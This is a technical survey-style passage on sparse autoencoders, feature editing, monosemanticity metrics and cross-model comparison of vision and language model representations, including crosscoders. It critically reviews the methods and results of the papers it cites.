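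The catalogued curve detectors in InceptionV1 left gaps at some orientations, where no neuron responded. Gorton showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some sparse autoencoder latents responded like the known neurons, and others responded to curves in several of the gaps. InceptionV1 evidently represents those curves through combinations of neurons, so inspecting individual neurons could not reveal them.

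Gorton's SAE also split up polysemantic neurons. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE replaced it mainly with a latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger L1 penalty, the third latent became weaker and the other two stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the third was a failure of the SAE, but it also means that a dictionary's contents depend on $\lambda$.

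Gorton called the paper a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count. In two layers, the SAEs covered only one of several parallel branches, on the assumption that each feature stays within a branch. Gorton later trained an SAE on all branches of one of these layers and found that even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight on the branch covered originally. SAEs for single branches therefore miss some features, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined that problem.

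### From a patch to an edited prediction

A latent's strongest images suggest what it responds to, but they don't tell us whether the model uses it. Stevens and colleagues combined both questions in one procedure for vision transformers:

1. Collect patch vectors from ImageNet pictures, subtract their mean, scale them to length one and train the SAE.
2. Choose an image and mark some patches, such as the wing of a blue jay. Encode the marked patches, add up their codes and list the latents with the highest totals.
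3. For each of these latents, display the images on which it is most active, with a heatmap of the patches where it fires.
4. Form a hypothesis, for example that the latent stands for blue feathers and that the classifier relies on it.
5. Change the latent's value, run the rest of the model and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

The last step needs some care because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. If the edited reconstruction simply replaced the original vector, the prediction might change because of the reconstruction error. Stevens and colleagues therefore compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ first and add it back after the edit. If latent $j$ has value $z_j$ and decoder vector $w_j$, and its new value is $z'_j$, the result is

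$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + (z'_j - z_j)\,w_j$$

The edit thus changes the original activation only along one decoder vector. If $z'_j = z_j$, the model receives the original activation unchanged.

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's CLS vector to recognise 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed the latent for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing the latent for yellow feathers changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing the latent for a black necklace changed the prediction for a Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

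They also trained a linear layer on DINOv2 to label each patch of a scene, such as "sand" or "bed". Suppressing a sand latent in every patch changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere stayed mostly the same. Suppressing a car latent removed the labels for the cars in a street scene, and also for a van.

These experiments are informative because the researcher predicts the outcome in advance, and random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce "gray kingbird". But Stevens and colleagues chose the latents by hand in an interactive tool and present individual cases without a success rate, so we don't know how many plausible hypotheses failed. Applying the same edit to hundreds of images, with edits of unrelated latents as a control, would be a much stronger test.

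### Steering captions and generated images

Other researchers edited latents to change what a larger system produces. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used LLaVA, in which CLIP's vision encoder passes patch vectors to a language model. They inserted an SAE between the two and set one latent to a fixed value in every patch. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" latent, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. In another example, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph but still described the strawberries and the cutting board.

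Pach and colleagues also measured the effect by asking LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word, then using CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images on which the edited latent is most active. With a white image as input, editing raised the average similarity across 1,000 latents from 0.212 to 0.259. A random image and class name score 0.185 and a correct pair scores 0.283, so the gain is about half the difference between them. Unlike the poem, this result doesn't depend on a well-chosen latent. But it required setting the latent to 100 in every patch, so it shows that the decoder vectors can push LLaVA towards a concept but is weaker evidence of what the latents do at their normal strength.

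Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their SAE belonged to the generator's text encoder, so its latents describe words in the prompt and not parts of a picture. They amplified one latent at a time and had a multimodal model name the attribute that had changed, such as "elderly" or "sunglasses". Then they used CLIP to score how well images matched prompts:

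- The original images scored 0.264 with the original prompt.
- The steered images scored 0.216 with the original prompt.
- The steered images scored 0.228 with the attribute added to the prompt.

Olson and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.216 to 0.228, which was statistically significant over 100 pairs. This rise is small compared with the drop from 0.264, which indicates that steering moved the images away from the prompt. The comparison also omits the original images with the extended prompt, so some of the rise could come from the added word alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

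### Measuring whether a latent has one meaning

Sparse autoencoders can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic scores. Lim and colleagues, following Fry, used label entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of a latent's activation that comes from images of class $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when all the images belong to one class. However, this score can't distinguish a latent with one broad meaning from a latent with several unrelated meanings. For example, a coherent latent for the colour blue would have high entropy, because blue things belong to many classes.

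Olson and colleagues partly solved this with WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree. For each latent, they found the smallest branch containing all the classes on which it is active, then computed the share of that branch's classes that the latent covers. A latent active on every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1. Across all 40 layers of a large DINOv2, only 479 of 491,520 latents (about one in a thousand) scored above 0.99, but so did just 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. One late layer had latents for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The score doesn't measure whether latents track colours, textures or anything else outside WordNet's tree, and a latent active on a single class automatically scores 1.

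Pach and colleagues' Monosemanticity Score (MS) needs no labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, as judged by a separate image encoder $E$, usually DINOv2. For every pair of images $n$ and $m$, let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of their vectors from $E$. Rescale the latent's activations over the whole image collection so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the results $\tilde{a}_n$. The score is then a weighted average of the similarities:

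$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the sum of the weights. This would give every sparse latent a score near zero, so the paper's reported scores, which go up to 1.00, only make sense if the denominator is the sum of the weights.

Suppose the collection has two photographs of parrots, one of a ruler and one of a street. The two parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and all other similarities are 0. If a latent has rescaled activations of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 on these photographs, only the parrot pair has any weight, so the latent's MS is 0.8. If its activation on the ruler is 0.5 instead of 0, the weights add up to 1.25, of which the parrot pair contributes 0.5, and the MS drops to 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.32.

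To compare the MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs, with three answers per pair decided by majority vote. The majority agreed with the MS on 79% of pairs. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56%, only slightly better than guessing. Agreement rose steadily with the difference and exceeded 90% when the scores were more than 0.5 apart.

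The best latents in Pach and colleagues' SAEs scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best original neuron of CLIP scored 0.01. The averages were much lower, at 0.12 to 0.23 for the last layer, depending on the SAE, and 0.03 to 0.06 for layer 11 of 24. The highest average for the last layer came from a Matryoshka SAE, in which a small first group of latents must produce a rough reconstruction by itself and later groups refine it.

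The comparison with the original neurons is also somewhat unfair. A neuron has some activation on nearly every image, so after rescaling, the weights are spread over nearly all pairs and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. This would happen even if the 16 images that activate the neuron most strongly all showed parrots. The latents' higher averages still suggest that they fire on similar images, since a sparse latent that fired on random images would score 0.01 too. But a latent may score 1.00 simply because it fires on two nearly identical photographs.

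A higher MS can come with worse reconstruction. With only one active latent per image, the average MS rose to 0.37, but $R^2$ fell to 31%. With 50 active latents, the average MS was 0.07 and $R^2$ was 75%. The score also depends on the encoder $E$ used to compute it. CLIP's original neurons score 0.48 when $E$ is CLIP, but 0.01 when it is DINOv2. The MS later failed as a common measure for different backbones.

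### How much of the model the latents preserve

Latents with clear meanings are of limited use if they leave out information the model needs for its tasks. Lim and colleagues tested for this with PatchSAE, which has 49,152 latents and encodes the CLS vector and all the patch vectors in layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16. CLIP classified ImageNet pictures without further training by choosing the class name whose text vector was closest to the image's vector. Its accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with the SAE's reconstruction, and 0.1% with every latent set to zero, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

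They then removed a few latents at a time. For each class, they ranked the latents by how many patches in that class's training images activate them. Removing the top latents for an image's class reduced accuracy sharply, but removing the same number of random latents, or of latents common to the whole dataset, had little effect until many were removed. This suggests that the information that separates classes is concentrated in relatively few latents. Keeping only the top latents for the class also gave good results, but this is weaker evidence because the correct label is used to choose which latents to keep, which itself helps CLIP classify the image correctly.

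Olson and colleagues tested whether a classifier could work better on the SAE code than on the original vector. They trained one linear classifier on the final CLS vector (for ResNet, the corresponding output) and another on its SAE code, both with ImageNet photographs. They then tested both on other image datasets with the same classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent, first for the original vector and then for the SAE code.

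| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard (ImageNet-A) | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

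Across the four collections outside ImageNet, the SAE code was better than the original vectors in only five of twelve comparisons, although Olson and colleagues describe these results as an improvement. The biggest change was DINOv2's loss of almost nine points on artistic images. The SAEs learned only from ImageNet photographs, so they may have no latents for what DINOv2 represents about paintings and cartoons. The gains probably don't come just from giving the classifier more inputs, because SAEs of this kind without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors.

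### Comparing models through their latents

Stevens and colleagues used their SAEs to compare CLIP with DINOv2. One CLIP latent responds to pictures of Brazil, including Rio de Janeiro, the flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The most similar DINOv2 latent they found was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP latent responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 latent did not respond to some of these examples, and the images that activated it most had nothing to do with accidents. They concluded that CLIP's training on captions leads it to group images by meaning across visual styles, and that purely visual training does not.

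This is plausible, since captions mention countries and accidents regardless of the picture's style. But the evidence comes from comparing two separately trained dictionaries by eye. DINOv2 may represent Brazil even if its dictionary has no latent for it. The information could be spread across several latents, lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or lie along a direction that an SAE with a different random initialization would have found. The published examples also start only from striking CLIP latents and look for the nearest counterpart in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2's most distinctive latents might have made CLIP look like the model with gaps. Even if the difference is real, captions may not be its only cause, because the two models were trained on different images.

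Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with an adapted version of itself to learn whether adaptation makes CLIP detect new things or connects what it already detects to the right classes. The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs and early layers of both the image and text encoders, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The same SAE can therefore encode activations from both versions, which makes the comparison easier because each latent is the same in both.

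The second explanation mostly fit better across eleven datasets. On a set of flower species, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88% on the classes that MaPLe had trained on. On average, 10.8 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active through it. The exception was EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 43% to 73%. There, 6.9 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, 4.1 became highly active, and 0.5 stopped being highly active.

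However, the SAE had learned from the original CLIP, so it has no latent for a feature that exists only after adaptation. Lim and colleagues trained a second SAE on an adapted CLIP, and removing latents had similar effects with either SAE. This supports using the original SAE for both versions of CLIP, but doesn't rule out that adaptation created a few new features. MaPLe also changes the text vectors that represent the classes, which could explain part of the improvement without any change in the image encoder. Both versions share CLIP's weights, so the overlap in their latents is not evidence about independently trained networks.

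### Where a latent fires and what causes it to fire

Most of these studies interpret a latent from the images that activate it most, and some also use the patches where it fires. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that these locations can be misleading, because attention mixes information between patches and a latent can fire on one patch because of something in another. For example, a CLIP latent they call "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor in a picture of spilled pills and a frowning face. A researcher who saw only the heatmap might label the latent "floor" or dismiss it as noise.

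Han and colleagues propose Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which traces a latent's activation back to the image patches that produced it. It starts from the latent's value at one patch and passes a relevance score backwards through the SAE's encoder and then through each layer of the transformer. At each step, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much they contributed. They call the resulting map of patches the effective receptive field. For the "despair" latent, this map highlighted the pills. For a "roaring face" latent, it covered the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

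They checked the maps with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they restored the original patches one by one and measured how quickly the latent's activation returned. Across the layers they tested, it returned faster when they restored patches in CaFE's order than when they ordered patches by how strongly the latent had fired on them, strongest first. CaFE's order did slightly better even for latents that fire on the object they stand for. A few patches on a blank background are unlike anything in CLIP's training data, which weakens the test, but this affects both orders.

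To estimate how many latents fire away from their cause, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents in each layer of CLIP's ViT-L by hand. Before layer 9, they found few such latents, all of which fired only on the CLS vector. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24, often for abstract concepts such as "three" or "knight in armour". Heatmaps are thus a reasonable guide for most latents, even in late layers. The 14% figure is rough because it rests on a subjective judgement of 100 latents from one SAE.

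CaFE identifies what in the image makes a latent fire, while the edits of Stevens and colleagues show how the latent affects the model's output. A latent could respond to exactly what its label describes and still have no influence on the prediction.

Misplaced activations could also distort comparisons between networks. A second backbone might have its own "despair" latent that responds to the same pills and frown but fires on the face. Correlating the two latents patch by patch would then show little agreement, even though they detect the same thing. Reducing each latent to one value per image would avoid this error, but then a latent for dogs and a latent for the lawns they stand on could look like a match.

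## Matching dictionaries that were trained separately

Researchers can compare the latents of two networks with existing kinds of SAE. They train one dictionary for each network, run both networks on the same inputs and pair the latents that are active together. The pairing is simple, but the conclusions it supports depend on which pairs the researchers keep and how good the two dictionaries are.

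### Activations instead of decoder vectors

Suppose network B is just network A with every activation vector multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$. We can turn an SAE for A into an SAE for B by replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}M^{-1}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $MW_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ with $Mb_{\text{pre}}$. The encoder then computes the same values as before:

$$W_{\text{enc}}M^{-1}(Mx - Mb_{\text{pre}}) = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

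Every latent keeps its activation on every image, but its decoder vector has changed from $w$ to $Mw$, which may point in any direction. We can therefore correlate the activations of two latents on the same images, as Li and colleagues did with channels.

Latents are also easier to match than neurons if the SAEs for both networks find the same features. In the example of whiskers and railway tracks, the rotation left every pair of neurons with a correlation of about 0.71. If each SAE has a whiskers latent and a tracks latent, the correlation between matching latents is 1.

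### Pairing latents across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to pairs of language models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Most of their SAEs were ones that other groups had already published. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other where SAEs were available:

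1. Run the same text through both models, about 30,000 tokens for Pythia, and record every latent's activation on every token. The two models must split text into the same tokens.
2. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other SAE with the highest correlation.
3. Discard pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that respond to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens. Also discard pairs in which several latents chose the same partner.
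4. Stack the decoder vectors of the remaining latents in two matrices, so that row $i$ of both belongs to pair $i$, and measure how similar the matrices are.

The rows in step 4 are latents, whereas Kornblith and colleagues' rows were images. Lan and colleagues used SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), two scores that are unaffected by rotation. RSA computes the distance between every pair of decoder vectors within each model, then checks whether the distances rank in the same order in both models. RSA is high if, for example, the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model and their partners are close together in the other.

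The middle layers were the most similar. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. In Pythia-70m, which has six layers, layers 2 and 3 were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160m. Early and late layers scored lower, and layer 0 showed no significant similarity to any layer. A late layer of two Llama models reached 0.3.

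Lan and colleagues usually kept 10% to 30% of the pairs, but sometimes fewer. For Pythia, they kept 7,553 of 32,768 latents (23%) between layer 1 of each model and 2,691 (8%) between the final layers. They kept 7% for the two Llama models.

### Whether selection inflates the score

Lan and colleagues chose feature pairs by their activations but scored them by their decoder vectors, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee a high score. Some sets of pairs with an average correlation around 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Picking the best-correlated pairs and then reporting that they are similar is therefore less circular than it looks. Still, the score can depend heavily on which pairs are kept. Lan and colleagues introduced the punctuation filter after noticing that punctuation pairs lowered the scores. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing the many-to-one pairs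 raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Their main baseline keeps the selected latents but shuffles how they are paired. For nearly all layers after layer 0, the real pairing scored higher than at least 99% of the shuffled ones. This rules out that any two sets of decoder vectors of this size would score well. But the search for high correlations could still have inflated the real pairing's score, because the shuffled pairs didn't go through it. Testing this requires running the whole procedure, including the search and the filters, on networks that have little in common.

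Lan and colleagues came close to this by comparing Pythia-70m with a copy whose weights, apart from the embedding layer, were random. Only 1% of pairs passed the filters, and both similarity scores were very low, so selection alone doesn't seem to produce high scores. The 1% is harder to interpret, because the SAEs in this test were trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion. With SAEs trained this briefly, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even between trained models.

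The high scores are therefore probably real, but they apply only to the latents that Lan and colleagues kept, typically a fifth of the dictionary. An SVCCA score of 0.70 also doesn't mean that two models share 70% of their features.

The number of surviving pairs is also an imperfect measure of sharing, because latents can match by accident. The published Pythia SAEs activate 16 latents per token, so over 30,000 tokens the average latent is active about 15 times, and many are active less often. If a latent fires on two tokens and one of the 32,768 candidates fires only on one of them, their correlation is about 0.71. The keyword filter would remove few of these pairs, since latents that fire on the same token will usually share a keyword. Accidental pairs would lower the SVCCA score but raise the number of matches.

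Groups of latents with a common theme often scored higher. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs for emotions reached 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled, and 126 pairs for calendar words reached 0.65, against 0.07. Lan and colleagues found that themed groups also scored higher than random groups of the same size, but they left a comparison with equally well-correlated pairs from the whole dictionary for later work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the higher scores come from the shared theme or just from better matches. Each comparison also stayed within one family of models, so the results can't show how much more varied networks would agree.

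### Predicting one vision model's components from another

Two large comparisons of vision models use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of SAEs. NMF approximates a non-negative matrix as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices, so it describes each item as a sum of parts. It typically extracts tens of components, not thousands, and doesn't limit how many are active at once.

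Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, call their method RSVC. It compares two models one image class at a time:

1. Collect images that a model assigns to the class and cut each into 16 patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarge every patch to full size and run it through the model as a separate image. This gives one activation vector per patch.
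2. Factorise the matrix of these vectors as $A \approx UW$, with ten components. The rows of $W$ are directions, like decoder vectors, and the columns of $U$ record how strongly each component is present in each patch, like a latent's activations. For vision transformers, $W$ may contain negative numbers.
3. Combine the patches from both models' images, keep each model's $W$ and recompute $U_1$ and $U_2$ on the combined set.
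4. Correlate every column of $U_1$ with every column of $U_2$ and keep the highest value for each component.
5. For a more accurate score, predict each component of one model from all the activations of the other.

Step 4 can miss features that both models have. If one factorisation combines a dog's ears and snout in a single component and the other separates them, no correlation will be high even if the models represent the same things. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore treat the highest correlation as a noisy lower bound. Step 5 avoids the second model's factorisation by fitting

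$$\min_{W^*}\ \frac{1}{n}\|A_2W^* - U_1\|^2 + \lambda\|W^*\|_1$$

This is the same kind of sparse regression that Li and colleagues used to predict channels. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out images. As expected, this score was usually higher than the best correlation from step 4.

A poorly predicted component may have little effect on the model's output, so Kondapaneni and colleagues added a replacement test. They replace one column of $U_1$ with the values predicted from the second model, rebuild the activations and run the first model's classifier on them. As a control, they do the same with values predicted from the first model's own activations. Worse predictions changed the class probabilities more when the component was important to the classifier, while replacing unimportant components had almost no effect. Similarity scores alone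 can also understate differences that affect the output. DINO and MAE models fine-tuned on bird photographs scored higher than the other pairs, but small drops in similarity changed their predictions about as much as larger drops did in the other pairs.

The RSVC paper tests whether the method finds a known difference by training two ResNet-18 classifiers on birds. In one training set, a small pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders. In the other, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it didn't help identify the species. The first model developed a component for the square. The second model's activations predicted this component poorly, with a correlation near zero, but predicted two other eider components well. This is a strong check of the method, though a bright square is much easier to isolate than most differences between real models.

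Kondapaneni and colleagues also varied the training of ResNet-18 in stages. Two models trained on the same birds from different random starts had highly similar components. Leaving waterbirds out of one model's training reduced this similarity only slightly, adding photographs of cars reduced it more, and pretraining on ImageNet reduced it the most. Networks that share no weights can therefore learn very similar components, at least at this coarse level.

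Among ImageNet models, most components had a similarity above 0.6, but a few were both important and hard to predict. One in ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting barbells. The prediction from a small ViT was too high for weight plates and too low for people, so Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the ViT has no feature for hands lifting weights. The ViT may instead represent this in a way that a sparse linear prediction can't recover. The number of dissimilar components also depends on the factorisation, and it rose disproportionately when Kondapaneni and colleagues doubled the total number of components from 10 to 20.

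### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared many more models but described each one more coarsely. They used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, an image database with 1,854 categories of objects, and took one vector $z_i$ per image from each model's second-to-last layer. They converted these into a table of similarities between images and factorised it:

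$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad S \approx WW^\top, \quad W \geq 0$$

Symmetric NMF produces a matrix $W$ with 50 columns, which Mahner and colleagues call dimensions. Each column gives every photograph a non-negative weight. The columns are directly comparable across models because the photographs are the same for all of them.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching of dimensions between each pair of models. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its matches in the other 161 models. Unrelated columns of non-negative numbers also overlap somewhat, especially if they have few zeros, so Mahner and colleagues corrected for the overlap that remains after shuffling the photographs.

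The highest of the 8,100 scores was 0.54. Repeated factorisations of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the method's ceiling. "Universal" here means that a dimension often recurs in approximately the same form. Untrained networks scored near zero.

Crowdworkers looked at the most heavily weighted images for 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the most universal dimensions involved kinds of objects. Some of the less universal dimensions could be unstable products of the factorisation, which would make them hard to interpret and hard to match. But removing the less universal dimensions damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing universal ones. The emphasis on objects may partly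 reflect THINGS, which has twelve centred photographs of each category. With more cluttered photographs, the models still ranked in a similar order (correlation 0.81).

Mahner and colleagues then averaged the 50 scores of each model and tested which properties of the models predicted the average:

| Property | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | No correlation (−0.04) |
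| Number of parameters | 162 | No significant correlation (0.08) |
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| Standard or larger ImageNet | 12 | No difference (p > 0.99) |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 | Contrastive higher, not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Images alone, captions or both | 9 | Captions alone lower, not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Training task, with the same architecture and images | 23 | Semantic tasks highest (p < 0.001) |

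The study concludes that no single design choice accounts for universality. This is well supported for accuracy and size, which were tested on many models, but weakly supported for the training objective. Comparisons of nine or ten models can easily miss a real effect, and the contrastive models' advantage was large (1.76 standard deviations). The last row shows that the task can matter, since networks trained to classify objects were more universal than those trained to remove noise, although all 23 networks scored low compared with the full collection. Training data may also matter. Among four models that differed only in training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

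Agreement with biological vision was a better predictor of universality. A model's average universality correlated with how well its dimensions predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex (0.74) and which of three objects people consider the odd one out (0.76). Further training to match human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models.

Universality depends on which models are compared. Most of the models here were convolutional networks, and many were trained on ImageNet. The ranking stayed mostly the same when whole families of models were left out, so no single family explains the result.

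The methods in both studies carry over to SAEs more readily than the numerical results do. Correlation on shared images, prediction from the other model's full activations, replacement tests and shuffled baselines all work with latents. But a dimension that groups animals is far broader than a latent for a dog's muzzle, and two networks could share the broad dimension without sharing the specific latent. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their non-negative dimensions can't recover features in superposition, which SAEs are meant to find.

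*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it trains a separate TopK SAE on each model's embeddings. It then checks whether each image has the same ten nearest neighbours in two models' sparse codes, which doesn't require matching latents. The sparse codes usually agreed more than the original vectors did, especially between models that take different types of input. MAE models agreed poorly with others on the original vectors but much better on the sparse codes. This suggests that some apparent differences between networks come from how they mix and scale their features. The study also reorders the latents one-to-one to maximise the correlation between whole codes. This maximum is above zero even for unrelated codes, so it needs a shuffled baseline too.

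### Cost, split latents and missing matches

Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on all ImageNet classes took Kondapaneni and colleagues almost 20 hours on one graphics card. About seven of those hours went to correlations and regressions that they would have to repeat for every new pair. The 162 models in the later study form 13,041 pairs, which at seven hours each would take over ten years on the same card. Mahner and colleagues limited the computation by using only 50 dimensions per model. Matching dictionaries of 6,144 latents with the Hungarian algorithm would take nearly two million times as much computation per pair.

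One latent can also correspond to several in the other dictionary. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for dogs and another has ten latents for equally common breeds. If every latent is either on or off and dogs are rare in the images, the dog latent's correlation with each breed latent is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. A one-to-one matching pairs the dog latent with one breed and leaves the other nine without a good match. Choosing the best match for each breed latent pairs all ten with the dog latent, which makes the dictionaries look more alike than they are. When Lan and colleagues compared layers 3 and 5 of the Pythia models, 8,170 pairs passed the punctuation filter, and 4,796 remained after they removed the many-to-one pairs. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found little difference between one-to-one and best matches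 for two SAEs trained on the same language model.

Regressing a feature on the other network's full activations can detect it even if that network's dictionary has split or missed it, but the feature itself still comes from a dictionary that may be faulty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports close counterparts for only about 29% of latents between SAEs trained on the same vision model from different random starts. If SAEs trained on two different networks match at a similar rate, the SAEs alone could account for all the unmatched latents.

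## Crosscoders: one sparse code for several models

Matching two dictionaries after training is unreliable because the SAEs themselves vary. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching step with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once. They published the work in October 2024 as a preliminary research note from Anthropic, and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting rather than a full paper.

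### Features spread over several layers

Researchers first developed crosscoders to explain a single network. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost like parallel branches. If a network has more layers than a computation needs, it may compute one feature across several of them. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE on one of the layers would then capture only part of the feature, much as Gorton's SAEs for single branches of InceptionV1 missed features spread over several branches.

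A feature can also stay in the residual stream long after the network has computed it. Suppose two features are present in five consecutive layers, and the network combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for the five layers would need 13 latents, most of them duplicates, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

To test for this kind of redundancy in real networks, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that many latents in the separate SAEs represented the same features. It also needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the whole model's activations with a given error. But training it took a lot of computation, because every latent has weights for all 18 layers. In large training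 runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

Most of the crosscoder's latents had their longest decoder vector in one layer and shorter ones in the layers before and after it. Many had substantial decoder vectors in most or all layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could also arise if one layer produced a feature by itself and the next layer amplified it.

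A latent with a long decoder vector for a layer helps to rebuild that layer, but the layer may have little effect on when the latent fires. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for eight layers of several language models. They set the layers' activations to zero one at a time at the crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent changed. They summarised the results as a score from 1, if a single layer has all the influence, to 8, if all layers have equal influence. The score was about 2, whereas the score calculated from decoder lengths was above 7.

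Demou and colleagues see this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. They roughly doubled the average influence score by building the weights for all layers from shared components and by hiding random layers during training. The low score could also be harmless, because neighbouring layers may carry nearly the same information. The encoder can then read a feature from one or two layers and ignore the rest, even though the feature is present in all of them. Either way, we can't tell from the decoder lengths which layers a latent depends on, and the same caution applies when a crosscoder covers several models.

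### One code and a decoder for each model

Nothing in the design requires the sets of activations to come from the same network. If we replace layers with models, the crosscoder becomes a tool for comparing them. Let $x^m$ be the activation vector of model $m$ for a particular input. The encoder adds up contributions from all the models, and each model has its own decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{\text{enc}}^m x^m + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W_{\text{dec}}^m z + b_{\text{dec}}^m$$

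The models share one code $z$, so latent $i$ has the same activation for every model. Its decoder vector $w_i^m$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction of model $m$'s activations, differs between models.

For two ViT-Bs, this amounts to joining their 768-number activation vectors end to end and training an SAE on the resulting vectors of 1,536 numbers. The first half of each decoder vector belongs to one model and the second half to the other. The models can have different widths, because each has its own encoder and decoder matrices. The crosscoder needs the activations of all models for the same input. But a later design, the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), computes the code from one model at a time.

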